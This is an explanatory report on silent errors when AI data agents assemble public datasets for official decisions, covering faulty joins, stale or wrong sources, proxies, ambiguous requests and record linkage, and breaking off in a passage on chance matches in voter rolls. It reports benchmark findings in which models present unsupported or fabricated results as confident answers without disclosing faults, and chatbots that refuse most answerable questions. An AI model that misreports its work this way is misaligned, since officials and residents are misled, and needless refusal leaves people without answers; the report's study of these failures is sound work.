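# Silent errors when AI agents assemble public datasets into evidence for official decisions

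## How AI agents turn public data into evidence, and what makes an error silent

A data agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that finds data, writes and runs code to analyze it, and reports a result. The user types a question in ordinary language and gets back a number, ranking, chart or memo. Governments publish much of the data as open data, such as census counts, weather records, budgets and maps. A council officer can now ask an agent for an analysis that used to need a statistician. Some of the agent's mistakes stop the program, which makes them obvious. Others lead to a silent error, which is a wrong result that looks normal and comes with no failure message or warning.

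People use the term "data agent" loosely. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems into six levels of autonomy, modeled on the scale for self-driving cars. At level 0, people do everything. At level 1, the system suggests a query, and a person runs and checks it. At level 2, the system runs queries and code itself, within a workflow that a person designed. At level 3, it also designs the workflow, under supervision. Levels 4 and 5 need no supervisor and were still a research goal when the paper was written. Even the systems near level 3 typically worked with hand-picked tools and data.

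People watch less of the work at higher levels. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey about privacy, describes agents that write their own queries, choose which sources to join and retrieve more data than they return, while no human inspects each action. The survey focuses on leaked data, but the same lack of inspection also leaves errors unseen.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a city council asks which districts most need cooling centres, the public rooms that cities open to residents in hot weather. Boston, for example, announced in a notice on its *Analytics Team* page that it would open its centres for the excessive heat warning of 1 to 3 July 2026.

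The agent has to interpret the question before it can look for data. No dataset has a column for "need", so the agent must choose something it can measure. It might multiply the number of very hot days in a district by the number of people over 65 who live there alone. It could just as reasonably count homes without air conditioning, or measure the distance to the nearest library. These measures can produce different rankings, and the council may never learn that the agent chose between them.

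Then the agent finds and fetches the data, which is usually held by several bodies, such as a weather service, a statistics office and the city itself. Agents now commonly do this through an MCP server, a program that lets them query a data source using a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The server connects the language model to the interface that the data owner already runs for programmers. The *eSankhyiki MCP Server* from India's Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation splits the work into four calls, in which the agent lists the datasets, browses the indicators, gets the filter options and fetches the data.

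The files an agent retrieves are rarely ready for use. They have blank cells, repeated rows, or dates in two formats, and the agent writes code to clean them. If it drops every row with a blank cell, it also decides which districts or years the evidence includes.

Most public data comes as tables. Each row describes one thing, here a district, and each column holds one fact about it. The weather table has the hot days and the population table has the older residents, so the agent performs a join, which combines the two tables by matching rows that share a value in a column called the key. If one column is not enough, the key can be a set of columns, such as district and year. Area codes make better keys than names, because two offices may spell a name differently. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) lists a join on a "brittle name field" among the mistakes that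 a confident answer can hide.

With invented figures, the weather table might look like this:

| Area code | District | Days above 32 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | Northgate | 9 |
| 02 | Harbour | 21 |
| 03 | Millfield | 14 |
| 04 | Eastbank | 17 |

And the population table like this:

| Area code | People over 65 living alone |
|---|---|
| 01 | 1,900 |
| 02 | 2,400 |
| 03 | 1,500 |
| 04 | 1,200 |

The join matches 01 with 01, 02 with 02 and so on, and puts hot days and older residents in one table. The agent then multiplies the two figures in each row. Harbour scores 21 × 2,400 = 50,400, far ahead of Millfield at 21,000, Eastbank at 20,400 and Northgate at 17,100.

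The last step is writing the memo that recommends Harbour. This step can introduce its own errors: *DSAEval* (2026), a data science benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems), found that agents sometimes wrote final reports that the code they had run did not support. More often, the memo accurately reports the results of the earlier steps, including any mistakes. Luo and colleagues count this among the main differences between data agents and general-purpose agents: an error in a general-purpose agent's work usually stays in one output, while an error early in a data pipeline spreads into everything computed from it.

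### What keeps an error silent

Now suppose the statistics office has redrawn its boundaries and given Harbour the new code 05, while the weather table still has 02. An inner join, the most common kind of join, keeps only rows whose codes appear in both tables, so it drops Harbour. Every multiplication in the memo is correct, but the memo covers only the three remaining districts, so it ranks Millfield first and recommends it.

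Agents make mistakes of this kind in tests. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that lost a whole year of data in an inner join that raised no error. Another agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side, but it merged them without a condition for matching the rows. This paired every row in one list with every row in the other, producing a tidy 25-row table with the wrong entries next to each other.

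A crash is much less dangerous than a silent error. If the agent had requested a column that does not exist, the program would have stopped with an error message, and someone would have investigated why the council had no ranking. But a language model can remove this protection, because it reads the error message and continues writing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) draws on 22 documented incidents in one working agent system. The paper uses "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into output that is coherent and fits the context but is false. In four of the incidents, the model turned material such as error logs or stale alerts into confident fabrications, including software releases that never happened.

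Invented citations, the best-known failure of language models, are easier to catch than an error like Millfield's score of 21,000. A reader who doubts a reference can search for the title and find within a minute, without special skill, that no such report exists. A search won't expose the error in Millfield's score, because the number appears in no other document, the two sources behind it are real, and links to both would work. To find the mistake, someone has to redo the join or at least count the districts.

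An error like this stays hidden when the code runs, the output has the expected form, the value is plausible, and nobody knows the true answer.

The fact that code ran is weak evidence that its answer is right. Dutta and Moharir gave 100 database questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. When it wrote queries directly, 84% ran and 20% returned the right answer. The best agents of late 2026 are much stronger, so the 20% doesn't indicate how accurate they are. The gap between the two figures is still informative, because a database will carry out any well-formed query, including one that answers a different question from the one asked.

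Similarly, an error is harder to notice when the output has the expected form. An empty table or a negative number of residents would have raised questions, but the council received a ranking, as it had requested. Anyone who expected five rows should also notice a 25-row table, but nobody sees those rows if the agent reports only an average computed from them.

Agents, like people, can miss wrong values that look plausible. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools that six models were using for tasks such as travel booking and file handling. Some faults returned an explicit error, and others returned a result of the right type with wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. The models treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the plausible wrong values in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no planted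 fault, so part of the 58.8% is probably false alarms rather than detection. Telling the models to check each result made no difference. None of the six models was among the newest, and the tasks were not statistical.

In a smaller test closer to public data, *AgentCheck* (2026) had five agents look up India's current population and planted a figure from the 2011 census in the response. Three agents reported it as current, while the other two read the year field and returned the latest figure. The 2011 figure looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the current one.

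The last condition distinguishes official use from testing. Researchers could count the errors in the tests above because each test had an answer key, which a council lacks. Dutta and Moharir note that the person who receives the answer often cannot reconstruct the query behind it. An occasional match with a known figure also offers only limited reassurance, because a flawed computation can produce the right answer. Of the 20 correct answers in Dutta and Moharir's test, 11 came from computations that failed the validity checks. This can happen when, for example, a wrong filter excludes nothing.

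If any one condition is missing, the error may surface. A councillor who represents Harbour, for example, would immediately ask why the district was missing. Someone is likely to notice the omission in a ranking of four districts, but in a table of several hundred census areas, noticing it is mostly luck.

### How far public bodies have gone

AI access to public data has developed quickly. According to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*, the AI company Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol in 2024 and handed it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, an offshoot of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Anthropic's Claude all support the protocol, so a public body that builds one server for it can reach the users of all four.

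France has an official server for its national open data platform. The platform's guide, data.gouv.fr's *Intelligence artificielle*, lists the server alongside a ready-made "skill", an add-on for AI assistants. The entry in the government's code catalogue, data.code.gouv.fr's *datagouv-mcp*, describes the server's purpose as letting chatbots "search, explore, and analyze datasets" in conversation, so the official offer includes analysis as well as retrieval. The US Census Bureau is more tentative. Its server, published on the code-sharing site GitHub, does not yet cover all of the bureau's data, and FedScoop quotes the bureau's chief innovation officer, Luke Keller, calling the protocol "one of many answers". The Government Publishing Office has released a server for congressional documents and federal statutes. Fellows of the U.S. Digital Corps reported large gains in accuracy from such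 servers in a pilot.

Outside government, Google opened its Data Commons collection of public statistics to agents in September 2025. Shah's *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (2025) suggests requests ranging from "What health data do you have for Africa?" to a report on income and diabetes across US counties. That report needs all the steps of the cooling-centre request, including the join. In Zurich, a developer built an open-source server for the city's more than 900 datasets, which are accessed through six different interfaces, and a private firm now hosts it (Liip, *City of Zurich's 900 open data sets now have an MCP server*). The civic group BetaNYC offers similar tools for New York data, and Hidalgo's *AI Tools for NYC's Democracy* (2026) presents them as a way to reduce fabricated answers. The Open Knowledge Foundation is building a prototype, *Traceable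 AI Answers for Public Data*, with governments.

A server shows that an agent can reach the data, but the evidence on whether officials rely on what the agent does with it is patchier.

Maricopa County in Arizona is a confirmed case of daily use. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the county launched its system in June 2026 after testing 11,000 prompts, and that the public version has since answered over 12,000 questions. One agent serves residents and a matching one serves staff, and both can query map data. Washington, D.C. has launched a comparable tool. Most questions in Maricopa are lookups, with about 14% concerning property tax and nearly 8% pet adoption. When a resident asks for the nearest facility, the system turns the address into a point on the map and calculates the distance to each candidate. These calculations use official data,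 but a wrong answer mostly sends one person to the wrong place, and that person soon finds out.

Boston offers a closer match to the council's question. Its chief information officer, Santi Garces, built a set of workflow templates that run on the city's MCP server. Each one sets up a complex analysis and returns formatted tables with a plain-language explanation, StateScoop reported, and one stated goal is better policymaking. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civic Analytics Skills for Claude* lists the project as active. The project uses live open data from Boston, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington, D.C., and its test suite includes queries across several datasets. A city government therefore has the tools to answer a cooling-centre question with an agent, but that is still some way from a council basing a vote on the answer. Garces took part in *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall*, a Data-Smart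 City Solutions podcast episode about the "growing gap" between what AI can do and what organisations have adopted.

Other cases are plans, or involve a different kind of AI. Detroit is only exploring map tools that would take questions in ordinary language, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Using AI to Build Shared Context for Governing*. New Jersey, according to the same article, already uses AI to link residents' records across food aid, Medicaid and other programmes. The state credits the system with finding about 100,000 families a year who qualified for benefits and would otherwise have missed them. It may not be a data agent in the full sense, but it joins official records at scale and people's incomes depend on the result. In France, *L'IA au service de la Data* (Chignard, Asselin and colleagues, 2026), by a working group with members from local authorities, lists tasks that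 AI could take on at each stage of a dataset's life, but does not show that anyone has put them into practice.

The closest evidence about regulators comes from two entries in the US government's 2025 inventories of AI uses. FedScoop found that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and the Treasury Department both mention efforts to deploy MCP servers. These entries show that the agencies intend to connect data, but not what staff will do with it.

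Even modest official use matters because official figures get reused. The Millfield ranking would go from the memo into a budget line and perhaps a grant application, and each new reader would see less of its background. Keller told the same panel that much of the Census Bureau's data already reaches the public "through indirect sources", and that language models amplify this old problem. Correction is slow because a cooling centre in the wrong district still opens on time and people use it, so nothing looks wrong. The harm in Harbour would appear, if at all, months later in hospital figures, mixed with every other cause of summer illness. Harbour's residents would then have to prove the ranking wrong without having seen the join that left them out.

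## Choosing a source, and stopping when the data cannot answer

The join that dropped Harbour failed even though the agent had the right tables. An agent can also fail earlier, by downloading the wrong table. Suppose the city's catalogue holds three files on older residents: one from the 2011 census, one from the latest census, and one that covers the whole metropolitan region. All three open normally and contain a column of plausible numbers. If the agent takes the 2011 file, the ranking may be wrong even if every later step is correct. If none of the files counts people who live alone, the agent should stop and say so.

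### How an agent finds a dataset

To choose a dataset, an agent searches the metadata, which is the title, description, dates and column notes that the publisher attached to each file. It can't read a whole catalogue first. The US portal data.gov, for example, lists nearly 300,000 datasets.

*A Reference Architecture for Agentic Hybrid Retrieval in Dataset Search* (2026) describes how a keyword search can miss the right dataset when the catalogue describes it in different words from the user's. Semantic search is meant to avoid this. A model turns each description into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the question, and the search returns the descriptions with the closest lists. In *OGD4All*, Siebenmann, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) built such a system for Zurich's open data. In their example, a question about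 "bicycles in the city" retrieves a file described as "urban cycling". Their agent can also split a question into three narrower searches, and it searches in German because the city's metadata is in that language.

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes an agent that searches portals such as data.gov and picks the result whose subject and columns best fit the question. The agent then gives the analysis step a preview of the file: the column names, the first and last five rows, basic statistics, up to ten distinct values from each column, and the publisher's codebook. A preview like this may not show that the figures come from an old release, or that two rows in the middle of the file contradict each other.

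When a search finds no match, the same agent widens it, for example from a county to the whole state. A researcher might do that too but would label the result, because an unlabeled regional figure is wrong in a memo about one district.

Some agents search the web instead of a dataset catalogue. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026) compares an agent that searches 90 million dataset records with one that uses ordinary web search and can draw context from the text of web pages. Web search reaches more material, including pages that repeat official figures second-hand.

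*UrbanDS* (2026) points out that benchmarks for data agents generally give agents the datasets they need, so most don't test whether an agent can choose a source. One exception is CoDA-Bench, which puts agents in file systems containing hundreds of datasets. Strong agents struggled to combine finding the data with writing correct code.

### The federal pilot

In July and August 2025, U.S. Digital Corps fellows at the General Services Administration tested chatbots on two federal datasets. This was the pilot mentioned in the previous section for its gains in accuracy. PLACES, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), estimates health measures for counties, towns, ZIP codes and census tracts. USAspending combines more than 400 government sources to track grants, contracts and loans.

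Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues describe three rounds of tests in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*. They wrote 18 questions about PLACES and 22 about USAspending. Some called for a number, some for an explanation of how the data worked, and some for a comparison or a trend. A typical question of the first kind was what share of residents in Wayne County, Michigan, experienced food insecurity in 2022. The answer is 19.4%, or 20.3% after adjusting for age.

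Even the answer key seems to contain a silent error. One question asks which Florida county has the most adults with depression, and the key lists Bradford with 5,110 and Putnam with 14,934. Neither county can plausibly have the most, because the same key lists about 193,000 adults with asthma in Miami-Dade. Putnam is also the key's answer to a separate question about the highest rate of depression, so whoever wrote the key almost certainly looked up the rate instead of the count.

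In the first round, the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (Flash 2.5) each received every question ten times. On retrieval questions, the chatbots scored 0% for USAspending and 2.1% for PLACES. On questions about method, both scored 100% for USAspending, while ChatGPT scored 93% and Gemini 88% for PLACES. Ordinary web pages explain the methods, but the numbers are in interactive dashboards that the chatbots could not load.

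When asked to retrieve PLACES data, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer in 73% of trials, while Gemini declined to answer in 63%. Wrong answers and refusals both score near zero, but only the wrong answers could mislead someone.

Most of the wrong PLACES answers came from confusing the year of a release with the year of its data. The CDC publishes most PLACES figures about two years after collecting the data, so the 2024 release holds the figures for 2022. When asked about 2022, the chatbots typically used the 2022 release. Mendoza and colleagues found a note about the delay on a third-party page for programmers, but not on the CDC's own methodology page or FAQ. They warn of a "veneer of authority", because a user who checks the link lands on the real PLACES website and has no reason to doubt the number.

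In the second round, the fellows put six retrieval questions per dataset to ChatGPT in seven ways. The simplest version was the bare question. Others asked for citations, named the dataset, or linked to the instructions for its API, the interface through which programs request data. Naming the dataset did not help. ChatGPT often fell back on secondary sources, such as news articles and government audit reports that cited USAspending but gave outdated numbers. When it had to write the API requests itself, only 17% were valid. In the last version, the fellows pasted the official response into the question, and ChatGPT read it almost perfectly, so its weakness was in retrieving the data.

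For the third round, the fellows built an MCP server for each dataset and switched to Claude Sonnet 4. They wrote ten new PLACES questions and used the 19 USAspending questions that their server could handle. With the servers, Claude answered every PLACES question correctly and 89.5% of the USAspending ones. Overall accuracy rose from 18% to 95%. The one wrong answer happened because part of the USAspending service was down.

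The gain is large, but it came mainly from replacing refusals with correct answers rather than from correcting wrong numbers. Without the servers, when Claude scored 18%, it declined every PLACES question and explained how to find the data. It also failed 15 of the 22 USAspending questions, mostly by reporting that it could not retrieve anything.

The questions were also much simpler than the council's. Most were single lookups, definitions or comparisons within one dataset, and none needed data from both datasets. The models are now more than a year old, so the low scores are also out of date. The 95% result is evidence only that an agent can fetch a known figure from a named dataset through a well-built server. The pilot did not test whether agents using the servers could choose among several possible sources.

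The servers also made the agent less likely to stop without answering. In the early trials, ChatGPT refused 22% of retrieval questions and Gemini refused 80%, while Claude with the servers refused in 3.4% of trials. This comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. Better evidence comes from three USAspending questions that the server had no tool for, such as how much the Department of Education committed in direct payments to individuals in 2020. Without the server, Claude tended to give no answer to such questions. With it, Claude sometimes used tools meant for other purposes and returned wrong figures. Three questions are a small sample, but the result is plausible because an agent with a tool that returns official numbers can nearly always return some number.

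### Searching a whole catalogue

Siebenmann and colleagues tested whether an agent could find the right data and stop when there was none. The agent had to search 430 Zurich datasets to answer 199 questions. The data could answer 169 of the questions, and almost a third of those needed two or more datasets. The other 30 had no answer in the available data. If the agent's search finds no dataset that fits, it tells the user and does not start an analysis.

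GPT-4.1, the best of 11 models, rejected nearly all the unanswerable questions, and the system found 94% of the relevant datasets. In the analysis test, 98% of its answers were correct, but the researchers had supplied the right datasets. An agent that had to find its own data would probably score lower, because missing a dataset usually makes the answer wrong.

A few errors remained. When asked what share of public parking spaces were for disabled drivers, the agent consistently gave slightly wrong answers because the datasets overlapped, a cause anyone could see by opening its code. The researchers wrote every question to have one precise answer and did not test ambiguous ones. Six Zurich officials who watched a four-minute demonstration saw value in the system, but worried most that it would give incorrect information and damage public trust.

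Montazeri and colleagues used looser questions, such as "Which NYC neighborhood has the worst nitrogen dioxide air pollution?" Their agent had to clarify the question, find a dataset, analyze it and write a report. Across five models, the full system beat a version without the specialised search component in roughly 80 to 98% of comparisons, which suggests that finding the data is a large part of the task.

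Their study provides little evidence about silent errors, though. All 50 questions had a suitable dataset, so the agent never needed to refuse. An AI judge scored the reports for consistency, completeness, relevance and readability, and did not compare them with known answers. The best model averaged 8.2 out of 10. A report built on the wrong year's file could score just as well, because its numbers would still be consistent.

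### When the evidence is missing or contradictory

The unanswerable questions in Zurich were the easier kind, because no dataset fitted them. Officials are likely to meet harder ones, where a file looks right but lacks one column or contains two values for the same fact. The agent should then say that the question can't be answered from the data, or ask for clarification.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, created 1,205 such tasks. They started with questions that spreadsheets or other data files could answer, then edited the files (or, in some cases, the question) until no reliable answer remained. They used seven kinds of edit:

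| Edit | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Remove a necessary column, or ask about one that does not exist | 396 |
| Blank out necessary values | 282 |
| Give two different columns the same heading | 208 |
| Add a record that contradicts an existing one | 148 |
| Remove data needed only at a later step | 121 |
| Remove one of several files | 32 |
| Remove structure, such as the sheet names that identify months | 18 |

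AI models made and checked the edits. Ten human experts then reviewed the tasks, and the researchers kept only those with at least 90% "valid" votes.

An agent scores 1 for a full refusal, which must give the correct reason and no concrete answer. It scores 0.5 if it recognises the problem but still offers a speculative or substitute result, and 0 otherwise. Because the reason has to be right, an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

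The best of the eight models, GPT-5.5, averaged 24.21%. Qwen3.7-Max came second with 14.92%, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13.58%, and the lowest score was 6.04%. GPT-5.5 earned part of its score from half marks. It fully refused only 13% of the tasks from one source and 20% of those from the other, and gave no valid refusal on about two-thirds of all tasks. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

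Scores depended heavily on the type of fault. Across all eight models, the average score was 16.49% when the researchers had deleted information and 0.46% when they had introduced a conflict. No model scored above 2.16% on either contradictory records or duplicate headings. This is probably because a missing column interferes with the calculation, whereas the code adds an extra row to the total like any other.

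One task used a factory's record of range hoods. The original file listed 43 units for one batch, and the researchers added a second record listing 25 for the same batch. The correct total was either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which record was right. Claude Sonnet 5 counted both records and reported 1,176, which is wrong in either case. Public data can cause the same error when a file keeps both an original figure and its revision.

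An agent may still continue after it detects a conflict. In another task, a staff file had two columns headed "Total Score". GPT-5.5 compared them and found that they differed in 399 rows. It then chose one because the software that loaded the file had left that column's name unchanged. The software had added a suffix to the other column's name only because that column came second. GPT-5.5 reported the share of high performers as 58.48%, without qualification. The other column gave 69.79%.

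Shi and colleagues also classified the failures on one of their two sets of tasks. Of these, 74.8% were silent errors in the full sense, meaning the model gave an unsupported answer with no sign of a problem. In others, the model noticed the gap but answered anyway, ran out of steps, or returned nothing usable.

When data was missing, the models often used a proxy, a different measure that stands in for the one requested. One workbook had a separate sheet for each month's staff records. After the researchers merged the sheets and removed the month labels, GPT-5.5 grouped employees by the month they were hired instead of the months they were employed. The resulting table was tidy but did not answer the question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to divide completed checks by required checks, but the column of required checks was missing. It divided by submitted checks instead and ranked business units by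 the resulting completion rates, which were as high as 100%.

A third model, Qwen3.6-27B, had to count the people who appeared in both of two lists. It detected that one list was missing but answered 0. The original lists had 30 people in common. In a fourth case, a Gemini model could not find the column of total scores, so it created one by averaging four partial scores. It reported a mean of 3.16 and 16% high performers. The original column gave a mean above 3.9 and at least 58% high performers.

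An agent could make the same substitutions in the cooling-centre request. If the count of older people living alone were missing, it might use the count of all older people, or of all people living alone. If one district's weather file failed to download, it might record zero hot days there. Recording a missing file as zero is never acceptable, but using a different count might be, provided the council knows which one the agent used.

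### Questions with more than one reading

Sometimes the data is complete but the request is unclear. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) took clear prediction tasks and made their goals ambiguous. One original task asked agents to predict the number of bicycle rentals, in a column called "count". The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a believable decoy called "val_2", and changed the instruction to "predict value". The files did not show which column was meant, so the right response was to ask.

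Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried 51 tasks of this kind and predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63% of them. These error rates are unsurprising, because the models had no way to tell the columns apart and could only guess. The correct column was "val_1" in 31 tasks and "val_2" in 20, so always choosing "val_1" would have been wrong 39% of the time. The serious problem is that the models never mentioned the ambiguity and presented every guess as an ordinary result. In a second set of 61 tasks, the researchers hid the measure of success, and 16 to 62% of runs failed silently.

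Stoisser and colleagues then let each agent ask one question before it started work, which another AI model answered truthfully. This recovered much of the lost performance, so the agents could use the missing information once they had it, but they were bad at judging when they needed it. They asked about tasks that were already clear when the instructions encouraged questions, and guessed on ambiguous ones when the instructions discouraged them. No combination of model and instructions tested avoided both problems.

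These tasks involved training predictive models, which differs from preparing a council memo, and the researchers created the ambiguity on purpose. Real column names are usually clearer than "val_1", but real officials don't always know the answer to a clarifying question and may take days to reply.

### Would instructions or better metadata fix it?

Instructing agents to refuse when the data cannot answer the question helps, but it is not enough. Shi and colleagues report that warning models about possible faults raised their scores significantly, especially those of the stronger models, but that reliability remained low. One difficulty is that whoever writes the warning has to predict the fault, and an instruction to check for missing columns offers little protection against a duplicate record.

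Better metadata is a stronger remedy for choosing the wrong source. The PLACES date error was largely a documentation problem, and it disappeared when Claude used a server built around the dataset. Metadata could also settle some contradictions. The conflicts in *TrustDABench* could not be resolved because nothing in the files showed which record took priority. A publisher could fix this by marking one record as the revision of another. The agent must still notice that the two records conflict, and Claude Sonnet 5 added up the range hoods without checking. Metadata also cannot supply a column that nobody collected.

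A server could make some of these decisions instead of the model, for instance by returning an explicit message when a request falls outside its data. Mendoza and colleagues suggest several such safeguards, but describe them as ideas rather than established practice.

An agent can also refuse too often. A chatbot that declines 80% of retrieval questions, as Gemini did, rarely misleads anyone but is of little use. Suppose officials ask an agent 100 questions, and the data are sufficient to answer 90 of them. The agent correctly stops on eight of the ten unanswerable questions, but also stops on a fifth of the answerable ones. It therefore stops 26 times, 18 of them needlessly. Officials who see mostly needless warnings will learn to click past all of them, including the eight correct ones.

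How much an agent should interrupt users with clarifying questions depends on how the answer will be used. A question is worth a minute of an officer's time when the answer will decide where a cooling centre opens, but it would annoy a resident who wants to know when the animal shelter closes.

An agent can also answer with a proxy and say so. GPT-5.5 did this in the staff-records case, stating that it had used the month from the hire date. A personnel officer who read that note would see at once that the table answered a different question. But the note helps only if it stays with the table, and an officer who copies the top row into a memo will probably leave it out.

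## Joining datasets: lost, duplicated and falsely matched records

An agent that has found the right files still has to combine them. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026), a paper on designing agents that query company databases, lists wrong joins among these agents' typical failures and calls the results "structurally valid but semantically wrong".

### Rows that disappear and rows that repeat

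An inner join returns one row for every matching pair, so it dropped Harbour, which had no match. For the same reason, it repeats a row whose key appears twice in the other table.

These two faults can cancel out. Suppose a city has three districts: A with 30,000 people, B with 20,000 and C with 30,000, which makes 80,000 in all. A second table lists the grants that the city paid to community groups. A received none, B received one and C received two. An agent joins the tables to work out grant money per head, and gets this:

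| District | People | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| B | 20,000 | £100,000 |
| C | 30,000 | £90,000 |
| C | 30,000 | £60,000 |

The population column still adds up to 80,000, because the join dropped 30,000 people in A and counted 30,000 people in C twice. The table also has three rows, which matches the number of districts in the city. Anyone who checked the total or the row count against a trusted figure would find nothing wrong.

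But C now appears to have 60,000 people, so its grants come to £2.50 a head instead of £5. The memo therefore shows C getting half as much per head as B, when both get £5. A, which got nothing, is missing from the memo. The citywide figure of about £3.13 a head is correct, so anyone who checks only that figure will miss both errors.

Other citywide averages would be wrong. Suppose the population table also records library visits, at two per person in A, four in B and six in C. The true average is 4.0 visits per person, but the joined table gives 5.5.

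The usual remedy for dropped rows is a left join, which keeps every row of the first table and leaves a blank where the second has no match. Here it would bring back A but still repeat C, giving a total of 110,000 people, which is at least visibly wrong. The agent should add up the grants for each district before the left join, so that no district appears twice. It also has to decide whether the blank for A means zero, which is true only if the grant list is complete.

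Rows also multiply when the agent matches on too few columns. If both tables have one row per district for each of three years and the agent matches on district alone, each district gets nine rows instead of three. Total grants triple but the average grant stays the same, so a report that gives only averages doesn't reveal the error. The 25-row table in *Fail Loudly* came from the extreme case, a join with no matching condition.

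Blank keys cause a similar problem in some software. SQL, the standard database language, doesn't match one blank with another, but pandas, a popular Python library for data analysis, does. If ten rows in each table have no district code, joining on that code in pandas adds 100 meaningless rows. Some software can reject a join when keys repeat unexpectedly, but the check is off by default.

### Codes that lose a digit or change

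Area codes are better keys than names only if both tables write them the same way. *The geographic alignment of primary care Health Professional Shortage Areas* explains that US county codes have five digits, two for the state and three for the county. County codes in the first seven states alphabetically, Alabama to Connecticut, begin with zero. A spreadsheet that reads the code as a number drops the zero, so 09001 becomes 9001. A table in *Building the Evidence Base for the Prevention of Raw Milk-Acquired Brucellosis*, for example, lists Connecticut's state code as 9.

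A program comparing text treats the state FIPS codes "9" and "09" as different values, even though a reader would understand that they mean the same state. If one file has lost its leading zeros, an inner join drops seven states, including California, and returns the other 43 without an error.

An agent can easily restore a lost zero because the codes have a fixed length. Connecticut's codes are harder to reconcile because the areas they refer to have changed. In June 2022 the Census Bureau's *Change to County-Equivalents in the State of Connecticut* announced that nine planning regions, with new boundaries, names and codes, would replace the state's eight counties. According to the data software company Firstlogic's *connecticut planning regions*, the old codes ran from 09001 to 09015 and the new ones run from 09110 to 09190. The bureau's publications switched between late 2022 and 2024,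 except those from the 2020 census, which keep the old counties. An inner join on county code between 2020 census counts and current county estimates therefore drops all of Connecticut.

The labels do little to distinguish Connecticut's old counties from its new planning regions. CTData's *Census Bureau Releases First Population Estimates for Connecticut's "County-Equivalent" Planning Regions* warns that the bureau's products call the new regions "counties". Old and new units can also appear in the same release. The Census Bureau's *Change to County-Equivalents in the State of Connecticut for 2022 ACS* explains that some tables in the 2018–2022 American Community Survey still use the old counties because new definitions of metropolitan areas were not ready in time.

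Connecticut's old county codes can't be replaced one for one with the new region codes, because the regions "do not map directly to the former counties", according to County Health Rankings' *Changes to county-equivalents for Connecticut*. Someone has to rebuild the figures from smaller units, such as towns, or do without county-level detail.

*Pediatric poverty and county-level cardiovascular mortality in the United States* took the second course. Its death counts for 2021 to 2023 used the old codes, while its population and poverty figures used the new ones, so no row for Connecticut had both deaths and population. The researchers left the state out of the county analysis and said so. They kept it in the state-level analysis by adding up deaths across the eight counties and population across the nine regions. An agent running an inner join would have produced the same county table without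 explaining why Connecticut was missing.

A change to a single county is even easier to miss, because few readers would notice one missing from more than 3,000. Shannon County, South Dakota (code 46113), became Oglala Lakota County (code 46102). *2002–2017 anthropogenic emissions data for air quality modeling over the United States* reports that some of its source inventories used the old code and others the new one. Oglala Lakota lies within the Pine Ridge Reservation and is one of the poorest counties in the country, so an analysis that lost it would slightly understate poverty.

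### Matching people without a common code

Lists of people or companies often share no identifying code. Record linkage means deciding which records in different datasets refer to the same person, place or organisation when no reliable common identifier exists. A false match links two records that refer to different things, and a missed match leaves two records of the same thing unlinked.

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method for linking records in 1969. It compares two records field by field and uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, which is below 1 because people move and clerks mistype. The second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people.

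If the field agrees, the pair scores log₂(m/u) points. If it disagrees, the pair scores log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is negative for any useful field. The total is the match weight, and each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. With invented but reasonable probabilities, the points might be:

| Field | m | u | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.002 | +8.9 | −4.3 |
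| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.000046 | +14.4 | −5.1 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | +9.6 | −2.3 |

Suppose two records agree on surname and date of birth but have different postcodes. Their match weight is 8.9 + 14.4 − 2.3 = 21, which multiplies the odds of a match by about two million.

The chance that a pair with a match weight of 21 is a true match depends on how rare true matches are. That weight multiplies the odds of a match by about two million, but two files of a million people each make a trillion possible pairs. If both files list the same million people, one pair in a million is a true match, and a pair with this weight has about a 68% chance of being one. If only 1% of the people appear in both files, the chance falls to about 2%.

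The analyst then sets two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one count as matches, pairs below the lower one count as different people, and someone reviews the pairs in between. Stricter thresholds produce fewer false matches but more missed matches. An agent whose code accepts any two names that are at least 90% alike has also set a threshold, but without estimating either kind of error.

### Chance matches on voter rolls

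Matching records on name and date of birth produces false matches in large files even when every record is accurate. A group of 1,000 people who share a name contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years (21,915 days), each pair has a 1 in 21,915 chance of sharing one. About 23 pairs (499,500 / 21,915) would then have the same name and full date of birth, although nobody is listed twice. Doubling the number of people would produce about four times as many such pairs.

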